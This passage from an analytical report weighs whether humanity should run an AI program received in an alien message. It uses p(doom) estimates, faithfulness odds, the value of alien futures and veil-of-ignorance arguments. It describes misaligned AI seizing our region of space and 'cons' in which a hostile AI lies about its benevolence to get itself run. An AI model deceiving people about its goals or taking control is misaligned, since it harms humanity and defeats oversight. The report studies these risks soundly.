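Most published figures give the chance of a catastrophe. If such a figure is right, *p* is at most 1 minus that chance. It may be lower, because people could avoid catastrophe and still waste their future.

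Experts surveyed in groups tend to give fairly low figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed a panel in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow, and at 10 per cent if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. The second figure is more relevant here, since Christiano's argument concerns a world with very powerful AI. Neither figure fits *p* exactly, because humanity might recover from losing a tenth of its people, and an AI might take control for good without killing that many.

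Users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a lower figure. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) reports that in March 2026 they put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median estimate was 10 per cent, and nine in ten estimates were between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. A 2023 survey put the same question to 1,321 human AI researchers. Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. The models' agreement adds little evidence because, as Kauk points out, they probably learned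 published estimates in training.

Higher figures come mostly from individuals and from people who sought out the subject. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), a note by the mathematician Klainerman, gives three. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, Irving's figure is about 50 per cent, and Williams's is 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or slowdown. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk averaged 50.5 per cent before the talks, and attributes the high figure partly to who chose to attend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known figures, some of them several years old. They range from below 0.01 per cent for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9 per cent for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist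 who writes about AI safety. Yudkowsky's estimate is above 95 per cent and Christiano's is 46 per cent.

The table converts some of these figures into the chance of faithfulness that the program would need, with *h* = 0.

| Estimate | Chance of catastrophe | Highest *p* | *q* needed if *v* = 1 | *q* needed if *v* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, AI only | 3% | 0.97 | 97% | none is enough |
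| Median expert, rapid progress | 10% | 0.90 | 90% | none is enough |
| Median language model | 10% | 0.90 | 90% | none is enough |
| Christiano | 46% | 0.54 | 54% | none is enough |
| Irving | about 50% | 0.50 | 50% | none is enough |
| Harvard audience | 50.5% | 0.495 | 49.5% | 99% |
| Williams | 70% | 0.30 | 30% | 60% |
| Yudkowsky | above 95% | below 0.05 | below 5% | below 10% |

If an alien success is worth half as much as a human one, the estimates from the expert panel, Metaculus and the language models all favor refusing to run the program. So does Christiano's own estimate. It would favor running the program only if he valued an alien success more than 0.54 times as much as a human one, or thought that humanity could avoid catastrophe and still achieve little in its future.

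Williams's and Yudkowsky's estimates favour running the program, but only if *q* is high enough. The earlier formula gave a *q* of 9 per cent when half of all AIs are faithful and the unfaithful ones are ten times as prominent. With *v* = 1, that is far too low to justify running the program on Williams's estimate, but high enough on Yudkowsky's. With *v* = 0.5, *p* would have to be below 4.5 per cent, so the decision would be close even on Yudkowsky's estimate. Williams's estimate also depends on governments and companies doing nothing, and if they still have time to act, *p* is higher than in the table.

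It is hard to know which experts' estimates of existential risk to believe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Some low estimates may therefore come from people who haven't heard the arguments for concern. But people who are already worried are more likely to study those arguments, so familiarity with them doesn't prove that the worried experts are right.

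Track records don't settle which estimates of existential risk to trust either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accurate predictions, to estimate that risk. The two groups' estimates differed roughly tenfold. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared their answers to 38 shorter-term questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025, and found the groups about equally accurate.

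Klainerman thinks the fears are overblown. He doubts that AI can keep improving itself without humans to supply new ideas. If he is right, humanity has less to fear from its own AI, which raises *p*. But the small self-improving program that aliens might send would also be less capable than its senders hoped, so it would be less dangerous and less useful as a last resort.

### Pessimism applies to aliens too

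A low *p* doesn't strengthen the case for running the program if whatever makes *p* low also lowers *q*. Suppose alignment is so difficult that only one civilisation in twenty manages it, and that humanity is typical. Then *p* is at most 5 per cent. If faithful and unfaithful AIs are equally likely to reach us, *q* is also 5 per cent. When *p* is exactly 5 per cent, the gamble breaks even at *v* = 1 and loses at any lower value. If *v* is 0.5, the gamble breaks even only if the aliens were twice as likely to succeed as we are, which is harder to believe if unfaithful AIs are more likely to send messages.

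The argument is stronger if the cause of failure is specific to humanity. We might fail because a few companies are racing one another, or because we have only a few years to solve a problem that a more patient civilisation would study for centuries. In that case, an alien AI could easily have better odds than ours. Meeting Christiano's condition that humanity must look worse than average requires a reason of this kind.

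Kauk also asked the language models for the most likely cause of a catastrophe. Loss of control, described in the question as the inherent difficulty of controlling agents far more intelligent than humans, made up 88 per cent of the answers, and competitive pressure only 10 per cent. These answers are better evidence of what people have written than of what will happen. But if loss of control is the main danger to humanity, it would threaten most alien civilisations too, and anyone who puts *p* near zero because of it has to explain how the senders escaped.

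Turchin takes the message's arrival as evidence that civilisations at our stage usually die out, which might lower our estimate of *p*. He adds that the program would then be less dangerous than it seems, because it would offer at least some chance of survival to people who otherwise had little.

This effect could be large. Suppose we think two theories equally likely: in the first, nine civilisations in ten get through our stage, and in the second, only one in ten does, so *p* starts at 0.5. If a message is nine times as likely under the second theory, its arrival makes that theory 90 per cent likely and lowers *p* to 0.18. With *v* = 0.5 and *h* = 0, the break-even chance falls from 100 per cent to 36 per cent. A receiver who would have refused any program before the discovery might then reasonably run this one.

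But Turchin's inference is about civilisations that disappear quietly. A civilisation that loses control to its own misaligned AI may not go quiet, because the AI would probably expand or broadcast in its place. Receiving a message is therefore better evidence for deadly wars or plagues than for misaligned AI, the failure Christiano had in mind. A civilisation close to building powerful AI may also have got past many of those earlier dangers. We would still need evidence from Earth to show that humans will probably build a misaligned AI.

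### A promise of rescue

Turchin's exception applies when an alien AI "claims to be safe and benevolent" and catastrophe seems near. But the same article describes a trap that begins with this claim, the "humanitarian aid con". The senders admit that their program is an AI and present it as a gift that will solve our medical and energy problems, but they lie about its goals. Turchin accepts that such an offer could be genuine, but a hostile sender has good reason to make the same offer.

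An offer to rescue us is evidence that the sender is kind only to the extent that kind senders are more likely than hostile ones to make it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the sender is kind. If 90 per cent of kind senders and 80 per cent of hostile ones would make the offer, receiving it raises that chance to only 22 per cent. The chance falls to 14 per cent if 90 per cent of hostile senders would make the offer but only 60 per cent of kind ones would, perhaps because the rest would send a plain warning or a library instead.

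A working gift would be weak evidence that the senders meant well. The message might contain a cure for cancer that doctors could test without running the AI, and the cure might work. That would prove that the senders knew a great deal of biology or had written a very general method for learning it. But a hostile sender with the same knowledge could include the same cure with almost no effort, and would probably consider it an excellent way to persuade people to run the AI.

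Another problem is that the promise concerns the AI's kindness, while Christiano's argument requires only that it be faithful. If the AI was faithful but not kind, honest senders would have to say that it would take our planet for their own purposes. That admission might be better evidence than a promise of rescue, since a liar would normally choose a more attractive story, but very few people would run the program after reading it. The admission would also become weaker evidence if receivers came to trust unattractive messages, because liars would then start to write them.

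Another trap on Turchin's list is the "unknown threat con", in which the senders warn of a danger to humanity, such as a hostile civilisation, and offer protection to anyone who builds the installation they describe. Believing the warning lowers our estimate of *p*, and believing the offer raises our estimate of *q*. Both changes make us more willing to run the program, and both rest on the word of senders who want us to run it. We would be safer if we had estimated *p* from what we knew about Earth before anybody decoded the message.

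## What an alien success would be worth, and when the total grows

The examples so far set *v*, the worth to us of a faithful alien AI's future, at 1 or 0.5 for convenience. Most also assumed that nothing of value would happen in our region of space after a human failure. Either assumption could be wrong, and changing either can reverse the decision.

### An alien future by human standards

Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, would call it a win if artificial and alien minds filled the future and enjoyed themselves in ways he could barely understand. He believes that machines can be people, and he hopes our descendants will meet aliens who change our ideas of what is good. But he doesn't think such a future will come about just because something intelligent is in charge.

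Soares makes the point with a story about humans who meet the drones of an alien ant queen. The drones would gladly kill the humans and lay eggs in their bodies, but they trade instead because the humans are too strong. When the humans learn that the queen is conscious, they ask why she wants them dead, since surely all conscious beings respect one another. The drones answer that only humans think this way. Soares thinks that wanting everybody to flourish, however strange they are, is a human value even though it concerns others. Some aliens may share it, but they won't have it just because they are intelligent.

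Soares guesses that one in three technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroys itself with misaligned AI, which would mean that most succeed. He expects that if a randomly chosen species got whatever it would want after careful reflection, the result would be much better than an empty universe. Evolution shaped the aliens as it shaped us, so they probably care about some things we would recognise, and he thinks species so cruel that an empty universe would be better are fairly rare. He also puts the odds at two or three to one that few advanced species are conscious.

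The comparison with human success is much less favourable. Soares suspects, without much confidence, that alien control of our region would be worth orders of magnitude less than control by humans who never built superintelligence. He expects those humans to achieve orders of magnitude less than humans with a fully aligned superintelligence. If "orders of magnitude" means at least a factor of 100 each time, *v* is at most 0.0001. A receiver who believed that, and was certain the AI would be faithful, would still run the program only if they thought humanity's own chance of success was below one in ten thousand, and few people are that pessimistic.

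*Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* takes almost the opposite view. Its speculative guess is that other spacefaring civilisations would produce 95 to 99 per cent as much value as humanity's would from the same resources. It argues that we know too little about any civilisation's long-run value to predict large differences, and that the arguments for humans being unusually good or bad roughly balance. The guess compares averages that include both successes and failures, so it puts *v* near 1 only if aliens align their AI about as often as we do.

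The two estimates differ mainly in how they treat our ignorance about aliens. If alien values are as likely to be better than ours as worse, then an average alien future should be about as good as a human one. But if we judge by human values, as Soares thinks we must, then we should expect a human future to be better even if we know nothing about the aliens. Human values are complicated, and a species with a different history would match them only by luck. How much better depends on how particular our values are. The difference is smaller if we care mostly about creating enormous numbers of happy lives, which many species might do, and larger if we also care about things like friendship and jokes, which far fewer would create.

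Even people who agree about most things can disagree greatly about the best use of a galaxy. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, gives an example from population ethics, which asks how the number and quality of lives affect how good a world is. Totalists add up everyone's welfare. Critical-level theorists think an extra happy life improves the world only if its welfare is above a certain level. If creating vast numbers of barely happy lives would produce the most welfare, a totalist might think the critical-level theorist's ideal world had only about 1 per cent of the value of their own. The critical-level theorist might think the totalist's ideal world was worse than nothing. Aliens who differed from us only on this question could therefore produce a future that we valued at 0.01, or at less than 0.

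The same essay gives a reason why *v* could be above 1. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, guesses that a future nobody steers by moral reasoning would be worth less than a tenth as much as a good compromise between moral theories, and that such a compromise would be worth less than a tenth as much as the best possible world. If humans kept control of their AI and used it mainly to make themselves comfortable, more thoughtful aliens might do a hundred times better with the same galaxies. But a receiver would have no good way to tell from a message whether its senders were that thoughtful.

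Soares also thinks that much of the value of alien civilisations may come from their meeting ours, but the received AI might leave nobody for its makers to meet. Christiano, arguing with Soares on a related point, said that an agent with even a slight concern for weaker beings would probably let them live, because this would use a tiny fraction of its resources. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. If the makers of the received AI were even slightly kind, humans might survive on a very small share of our region, and *v* would rise far out of proportion to that share.

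### What an unfaithful AI might be worth

Barnett, who saw little reason to gamble on an alien AI, has also argued that an AI that escapes its makers' control may matter morally in its own right. A paperclip maximiser could be conscious and enjoy its work. Wanting a paperclip is no sillier than wanting a luxury watch, and a total utilitarian, who wants as much satisfaction as possible no matter who has it, should welcome satisfying either desire. Barnett doubts that consciousness is rare. Humans and octopuses both seem to be conscious, but their last common ancestor was a very simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness probably evolved at least twice.

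Soares disagrees about consciousness. He is about 90 per cent confident that, out of hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than one in a hundred would be conscious. In another of his stories, an AI fills galaxy after galaxy with elaborate puppet shows, no two alike, but nobody watches them and the AI feels nothing about them.

Christiano's objection would hold even if Barnett were right about consciousness. He thinks people who expect to be happy for their AI descendants are imagining something like children, when an AI might just as easily resemble an automated company that spreads through space maximising profit. He also argues that what an AI wants matters far more than what it feels. If we wouldn't be glad for it to get what it wants, we shouldn't expect much value as a side effect, because nobody would be arranging matter to create it. This seems right if the best uses of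 resources are far better than ordinary ones. A total utilitarian who thought any satisfied mind was nearly as good as any other would have less reason to accept the argument.

Barnett's argument is also stronger for an AI made on Earth than for one in a message. He expects human-built AIs to learn from human writing and pick up many of our ideas about what is worth having, even if they don't end up with our values. The received program might learn from our writing too, but only to pursue goals it already had. Anyone persuaded by Barnett should therefore think better of the misaligned AI that humans might build, and so see less reason to replace it with an alien one.

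Some alignment researchers have put rough numbers on these views. In one discussion, a participant guessed that a future under other people's control would keep about two thirds of the value it would have under his, and that a future under a misaligned AI would keep about a ninth. By those guesses, the misaligned AI's future would be worth about a sixth as much as the one under other people's control. Another participant thought the expected value of the misaligned AI's future was negative.

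Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, separates the question of how good somebody's future would be from the question of how we should treat them. He imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people whose main interest is making paperclips at home. A liberal society would have no objection to them. He then imagines that they become so productive that, without cheating or threatening anyone, they come to control most of the future's resources and turn nearly all of them into paperclips, while everyone else lives safely on the rest. Carlsmith considers this a catastrophic waste, but very different from murder or theft. He thinks we should respect peaceful people who value things we find pointless, and that this respect may not depend on whether they are conscious.

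Respect of this kind doesn't raise *v* or *h*. It gives us a reason not to attack a civilisation of paperclip makers, but no reason to give them our region. Carlsmith also limits it to those who leave other people's lives and property alone. An alien AI that took the Earth for its makers would not qualify, even if it later built something beautiful.

An unfaithful AI's future could also have negative value. A reader who had helped write a paper on the risk of astronomical suffering raised this in reply to Christiano. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest thing that does. A superintelligence might build huge numbers of worker robots or lesser programs and make them capable of pain because they worked better that way. If it was indifferent to suffering, it would have no reason to look for a kinder design. An indifferent AI will probably create many programs that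 suffer if very simple ones can, but it may create few or none if suffering requires a special kind of self-awareness.

A participant in the discussion of misaligned AI guessed that the worst use of computing power might be five times as bad as the best use is good. If human success means putting our region to the best use, an AI that devoted 2 per cent of it to the worst kind of suffering and wasted the rest would make *h* equal to −0.1. Accidental suffering would probably be much milder, so it would have to fill far more of the region to do the same damage.

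The danger remains even if the AI is faithful to its makers. The paper on suffering also warned about an AI designed to care only about humans, which might ignore the pain of every other mind, including the programs it runs. Aliens who cared only about their own kind could build a faithful AI with the same fault. Soares expects both the best and the worst alien futures to come from conscious species, though he gives almost no chance to a future as bad as possible.

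### Adding and transferring

The gain from running the program depends on what would have happened to our region otherwise, so running it might not improve anything even if *v* is high.

If humanity would have succeeded, the program only transfers the region to someone else. With *v* = 0.5, the region loses half its worth. Soares considers a similar transfer between two successful civilisations. If humans held three times as much space as some aliens, giving them a third of it would leave both sides equal, but he doubts that we should. He thinks humans care a lot about fairness, but not enough to justify the loss. He makes an exception for gifts that are part of a bargain between different possible worlds.

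If humanity dies out in a war or plague and leaves no AI behind, our region of space is left unclaimed. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* points out that descendants of other animals on Earth or aliens from elsewhere could settle it, though they might make worse use of it than we would. A faithful alien AI that started now would gain the time before those settlers arrived and any galaxies they would never have reached.

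If humanity builds a misaligned AI that spreads through space, anyone who comes later will find the region occupied. A faithful alien AI would make the most difference in this case, because it would replace something that might be worthless and would otherwise last.

The table assumes that *v* is 0.5, that an unfaithful AI's future is worth nothing wherever the AI comes from, and that later settlers would make our region worth 0.25.

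| What happens without the program | Worth of our region | Change if the alien AI is faithful | Change if it is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity succeeds | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Humanity dies out and others settle later | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| A misaligned human-built AI takes the region | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |

In the middle row, an unfaithful AI would waste our region and also keep it from everyone who might have used it well. *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* argues similarly that if aliens would otherwise take most of our space and do something good with it, a misaligned AI built by humans that takes it first is worse than no AI at all. On that view, people who were sure they would fail to align an AI should try to fail in a way that leaves the space to someone else.

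To include all this in the calculation, let *e* be the average worth of our region when humanity fails unaided. Leaving the program alone is then worth *p* + (1 − *p*)*e*, and running it is better if

*qv* + (1 − *q*)*h* > *p* + (1 − *p*)*e*.

If *v* is greater than *h*, the chance of faithfulness must be above

(*p* + (1 − *p*)*e* − *h*) / (*v* − *h*).

With *p* = 0.2, *v* = 0.5 and *h* = 0, the required chance of faithfulness is 40 per cent when *e* is 0. If *e* is 0.25, refusing is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, and the required chance doubles to 80 per cent. Someone with no hope for humanity (*p* = 0) would need a 50 per cent chance when *e* is 0.25, but any chance above zero would be enough when *e* is 0.

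But *e* is an average over different kinds of failure, and Christiano's argument is about only one of them, misaligned AI. If every failure produced a misaligned AI that seized our region and whose future was worth nothing, *e* would be 0 and the required chance would stay at 40 per cent. The required chance would rise to 48 per cent if one failure in five left the region free for later settlers, and to 60 per cent if half did.

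An AI that destroys humanity won't necessarily go on to fill the galaxies. *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* assumes that only half of misaligned AIs would lead to a spacefaring civilisation. Killing everyone takes less ability than killing everyone and surviving afterwards, so the first AI able to kill everyone might also wreck the industry that keeps its own computers running. Developers may also train their AIs not to care about surviving, and some of that training might last even if the rest of alignment failed. However, an AI able to defeat humanity for good could probably also keep itself running.

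A misaligned AI's future may also be worth something. If a misaligned AI from Earth always took the region and made it worth a sixth of a human success, but an unfaithful alien AI's future was worth nothing, the required chance would be 67 per cent. If the alien AI's future was also worth a sixth, the required chance would be 50 per cent. In this example, assigning value to misaligned AIs' futures therefore weakens the case for the program, even when alien AIs are included.

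### Who else would come

How much a free region is worth depends on whether anyone else would reach it. *Other civilizations would recover 84% of our cosmic resources* gives a best guess that, if we never left Earth, 84 per cent of the space humanity might have used would go to other civilisations. A more conservative estimate is 64 per cent.

Both figures depend on a disputed question about how to make decisions. According to causal decision theory, people should consider only what their choice causes. According to evidential decision theory, they should also consider what it tells them about the choices of others who think as they do. If the universe is large enough, it contains exact copies of us on planets we could never reach, and they will choose whatever we choose. A universe with many civilisations probably has more of these copies than a nearly empty one, so an evidential decision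 theorist gives more weight to a crowded universe, where other civilisations would take most of what we left. A causal decision theorist ignores the copies and gives most weight to the possibility that we are nearly alone, because then we have the most space to gain. In that case hardly anyone else would use the space we left, and *Other civilizations would recover 84% of our cosmic resources* accepts that its conclusion is mostly wrong.

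A real message would make this disagreement less important, since it would show that at least one other civilisation had existed within range. Even a causal decision theorist would then have reason to expect visitors.

The value of *e* is lower than the share that others recover, because some of those others will have lost control of their own AI. Suppose later settlers would reach three quarters of our region, a figure between the two estimates. If two thirds of them are faithful successes, as Soares guesses, and each success is worth 0.5 to us, a free region is worth 0.75 × 2/3 × 0.5, or 0.25, the figure in the table. A lower *v* would also lower the value of a free region, because its settlers would be aliens too.

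The aliens most likely to reach us may be the senders themselves. If they are expanding behind their signal, their ships will eventually arrive, presumably with the same AI. Ships from 100 million light years away might arrive 25 to 100 million years after the message. If humans had died out by then and left the region free, it would end up with the same owners as if humans had run the program.

Running the program would then gain very little. Let *W* be the worth of running it, *qv* + (1 − *q*)*h*, and let *L* be the share of our region's worth that disappears while the ships are on their way. If every human failure leaves the region free for the sender, refusing is worth *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *L*)*W*, so running the program is better only if

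*W* > *p* / (*p* + *L* − *pL*).

With *p* = 0.2 and *L* = 0.01, *W* must be above 0.96. An AI whose success was worth half as much as ours could not meet that condition, however faithful it was. By running it, the receivers would give up a 20 per cent chance of a human future, and the only gain would be that aliens who were coming anyway could start a little sooner.

The program adds far more to the total if its senders can transmit but can't travel, as in Turchin's version of the galaxy, where nobody leaves home. It also adds more if a misaligned human-built AI would have taken the region before the senders' ships arrived. Soares expects two civilisations with fully developed technology to trade instead of fighting, since neither could easily destroy the other. The ships might therefore trade for something from the human-built AI, but they wouldn't get the region.

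### The cost of starting late

Delay matters because the universe is expanding. Light that leaves Earth today can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16 billion light years away, but anything farther is receding too fast. Each year of delay brings that limit one light year closer, measured by where the galaxies are now, so the volume within reach shrinks by roughly one part in five billion a year.

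At that rate, a delay of 25 million years puts about half a per cent of the reachable galaxies out of range, a delay of 100 million years about 2 per cent, and a delay of a billion years about a sixth. These figures assume travel at almost the speed of light, though slower ships would lose similar proportions of the smaller volume they could reach.

The losses matter most to a civilisation that has the whole reachable universe to itself. Soares thinks the nearest aliens are probably more than 100 million light years away, and that human actions put at stake a sphere around the Earth with a radius of about 250million light years. A neighbouring civilisation could still reach galaxies that close to it for a very long time. Later settlers would still find less than we would have, because stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses it. *Other civilizations would recover 84% of our cosmic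 resources* says its estimate would be lower if resources decay quickly.

Neighbours could take a long time to reach the middle of that sphere. Hanson and colleagues estimated that we might meet an expanding civilisation in 200 million to 2 billion years if we expand too. If humans stayed at home and the aliens expanded as fast as we would have, they would take roughly twice as long to reach Earth.

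A new civilisation from Earth might be quicker. *Other civilizations would recover 84% of our cosmic resources* estimates that the Earth will stay habitable for another one to two billion years, long enough for another intelligent species to evolve if humans die out but other complex life survives. Christiano had the same hope when he proposed leaving messages for our successors. If such a species appeared after 100 million years in an otherwise empty universe, it could still reach about 98 per cent of the galaxies we could have reached, with the rest lost to cosmic expansion. This could make *e* substantial even if no aliens ever came. But nobody knows how likely intelligence is to evolve again, and a misaligned AI that wanted the Earth's materials would leave no animals from which intelligence could evolve.

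All these delays are far longer than humans might need to study a message. If the expansion of the universe were the only loss from waiting, a thousand-year delay would lose about one five-millionth of the reachable galaxies. In Christiano's argument, the reason to hurry is the AI that humans may be about to build.

### Whose total grows

Christiano's claim about "growing the pie" depends on which users of the universe count. If any capable AI counts, the program adds nothing in the case that worried him, since a misaligned AI from Earth would use our region too. The total would grow only if our region would otherwise stay empty, and then only by the part that others would have reached too late or not at all.

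The claim works better if we count only what civilisations use for their own purposes. By that measure, a region under a misaligned AI is wasted, and giving it to a faithful alien AI adds a whole region to the total. This is probably closer to what Christiano meant. But this measure counts the ant queen's success as equal to ours, and people who care what the region is used for will want a reason to count it that way.

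In a comment under *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI*, a reader asked whether its reasoning required a kind of alignment that wasn't tied to human values. The author replied that impartial people who don't believe in objective moral truth should treat their own species' tastes and those of aliens alike. On this view, if we value something only because humans happen to value it, we should also value what aliens happen to care about. This puts *v* near 1 more or less by definition. Soares also considers himself impartial but rejects this version of impartiality. He thinks we should be kind to the ant queen and still prefer a galaxy of friends to a galaxy of ants.

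If moral questions have objectively correct answers, neither civilisation chooses the standard, and both might fall far short of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that the preferences of advanced civilisations might also provide an outside standard, by setting norms that we and our AIs ought to follow. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that this depends on poorly supported assumptions, including that aliens and superintelligent AIs will come to think alike. A receiver would also have to work out what those civilisations preferred, and a message from one would be poor evidence of what the others prefer.

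A simpler approach is to add the two measures. Suppose that humans and aliens each value the other's success at half their own, and that a misaligned AI's future is worth nothing to either. If a faithful alien AI takes our region from successful humans, the region's worth falls from 1 to 0.5 for humans and rises from 0.5 to 1 for the aliens, so the total stays at 1.5. If it takes the region from a misaligned AI instead, the region's worth rises from 0 to 0.5 for humans and from 0 to 1 for the aliens, so the total rises from 0 to 1.5.

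By this joint measure, with *h* and *e* at 0, running the program is better whenever *q* is greater than *p*. This matches Christiano's rule of choosing whichever AI is more likely to be faithful to somebody, but it doesn't require humans to value an alien future as much as their own. It holds for any positive *v*, provided humans and aliens value each other's success equally.

The joint measure and the human one can still lead to different choices. With *p* = 0.2 and *v* = 0.5, running the program is better on the joint measure if *q* is above 20 per cent, but by human values alone *q* must be above 40 per cent. If *q* is 30 per cent, running the program raises the expected worth of our region to the aliens from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers its expected worth to us from 0.2 to 0.15. The total grows but the result is worse by human values, so humans would need some further reason to agree.

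## Choosing as if we did not know which civilisation is ours

Running the program can leave humans worse off by their own values, even when humans and aliens gain overall. Christiano's moral argument for cooperating, that we might as easily have been the senders, gives us a reason to accept that loss. Someone who didn't know which civilisation was theirs would want a good program to be run, because their own civilisation might have sent it.

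But that person might also turn out to be a receiver who gives up a planet. Their choice depends on how they weigh the two possibilities, and the two thinkers most closely associated with the veil of ignorance disagreed sharply about how to do so.

### Harsanyi's odds and Rawls's caution

A rich man who praises low taxes may only be looking after himself. In *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking*, the economist John Harsanyi (1953) argued that, to judge impartially, the man would have to choose a distribution of income while having an equal chance of landing in any position in it, from top to bottom.

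This turns a moral question into a choice under risk. Economists already had a theory of such choices, in which a rational person takes the option with the highest expected utility. Utility measures how strongly the person wants an outcome, judged by the gambles they would accept to get it. If they have an equal chance of being each of *n* people, their expected utility is the sum of everyone's utilities divided by *n*, so the impartial chooser maximises average welfare.

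Harsanyi's *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955) reached a similar result without the imaginary lottery. It assumed that individuals and society both rank risky options consistently, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. These assumptions imply that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

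John Rawls gave the veil of ignorance its name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thought the most just structure for a society was the one its members would choose before they knew their place in it. Behind the veil, they don't know their class, their talents or even what they think makes a life worth living. They have no basis for giving each position a probability, so they can't calculate how well they would do on average. They choose only once, and some possible lives would be intolerable. Rawls concluded that they would secure basic liberties for everyone and then accept inequalities only if these improved the worst position.

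Suppose one arrangement gives two people utilities of 10 and 2, and another gives them 5 each. Harsanyi would choose the first, with an average of 6, and Rawls's parties would choose the second. Harsanyi later complained that anyone who always guarded against the worst outcome could never cross a street. Rawls would have answered that crossing a street is a poor model for a choice that fixes one's whole life, and that people can't be expected to keep an agreement that sacrifices them to raise the average.

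Both men were writing about members of one society, who produce things together and have to share them, whereas civilisations that have never met produce nothing together. Rawls did not apply his rule about the worst position even to relations between countries, so applying it to relations between civilisations in different galaxies goes well beyond what he proposed.

### One sender and a hundred receivers

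The following example is this report's own. One civilisation broadcasts its AI, and 100 others receive it. Each of the 101 starts with one region of space. The sender's AI has a 0.6 chance of being faithful, and each receiver would have a 0.2 chance of succeeding alone. If the receivers run the sender's AI, it takes every region, and all of them are worthless if it is unfaithful.

Suppose first that everyone counts every civilisation's success equally. Running the program gives 0.6 × 101, or 60.6 expected successes. Refusing gives 0.6 from the sender and 20 from the receivers, for a total of 20.6. A party with an equal chance of being any of the civilisations would want the receivers to run the program, as Christiano thought.

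Now suppose that each civilisation cares only about regions used for its own purposes, and that twice as many regions are twice as good. A party behind the veil has one chance in 101 of being the sender, who would expect 60.6 regions if everyone ran the program. The party therefore expects 0.6 of a region on average if everyone runs it, against 20.6/101, or 0.204, if everyone refuses. Running the program is still better on average, but the party now has a 100 in 101 chance of getting nothing from it.

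Few people would want to stake their whole future on a lottery like that. Suppose that the value of space to a civilisation grows as the square root of the number of regions it holds, so that four regions are worth twice as much as one, and 101 about ten times as much. Running the program is then worth 0.6 × √101/101, or 0.06. Refusing is still worth 0.204, because no civilisation that succeeds has more than one region, and the square root of one is one.

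Rawls's parties would also refuse to run the program. A receiver has a 0.2 chance of success by its own values if everyone refuses, and no chance if everyone runs it.

| What the parties go by | Everyone runs it | Everyone refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Every success counts alike | 60.6 | 20.6 |
| Own regions only, in proportion to their number | 0.6 | 0.204 |
| Own regions only, by the square root | 0.06 | 0.204 |
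| The worst position, by its own values | 0 | 0.2 |

To get Christiano's answer in this example, the parties have to treat each position as equally likely to be theirs and choose what does best on average, as Harsanyi did. They must also either care about strangers' success as much as their own or value extra space almost as much when they already have plenty. With these numbers, the second option requires that doubling a civilisation's regions make its future at least 70 per cent better. Somebody who wants as many happy lives as possible would meet that condition, since they would value 101 regions 101 times as much as one. But most people want a good future for a world they recognise, and a hundred more galaxies would add little to that.

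The number of receivers also matters. Christiano wrote that we are as likely to be them as us, which is true if there is one sender and one receiver. In that case, with square-root returns, running the program scores 0.42 and refusing scores 0.40. With three receivers they tie, and with more than three, refusing scores higher. A broadcast that reached us would probably reach many others, so a party that did not know which civilisation was its own would be far more likely to be a receiver than the sender.

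### When the receivers are desperate

A 0.2 chance may be too hopeful for the civilisation Christiano was writing about, which expects to fail. If the receivers have no chance alone, as *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* in effect assumes, running the program is better even with square-root returns, at 0.06 against 0.006. The worst position is then worth nothing under either policy. With square-root returns, running the program remains better as long as each receiver's own chance is below about 5.4 per cent.

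Receivers needn't all follow the same policy, though. Suppose 75 of them are certain to fail alone and the other 25 have a 0.8 chance of success, so the average chance is still 0.2. If only the 75 run the program, the expected number of successes is 0.6 × 76 + 25 × 0.8, or 65.6, which is higher than under either policy in the table. With square-root returns, the average is 0.25, against 0.204 if everyone refuses. No receiver loses anything by its own values, since those that give up their regions were going to lose them anyway.

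A rule that only desperate civilisations should run the AI therefore does at least as well as refusal by every measure in the table, as long as an unfaithful AI is no worse than nothing. This is close to Christiano's conclusion, which applied only to civilisations with worse prospects than average. But receivers have to know whether they are desperate. A civilisation that wrongly believes it is desperate gives up an 80 per cent chance of success, and the people most convinced that humanity is doomed may be mistaken.

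Senders could make the choice much easier. If they also chose from behind the veil, they would have to consider that they might be receivers, so they might build an AI that shared space with receivers. With square-root returns, a faithful AI that left each receiver a ninth of its region to use as it liked would give the receiver 0.6 × ⅓, or 0.2, which is what it could expect alone. The sender would still have about 90 regions. If value grows in proportion to space, the receiver would have to keep a third of its region. Everybody, including Rawls's parties, could then accept the program. But Christiano's argument doesn't require senders to be this considerate, and receivers would have no easy way to check whether they were.

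### Why a receiver should be bound

Anyone who has decoded an alien program knows that they are a receiver, so it isn't obvious why they should choose as if they didn't know.

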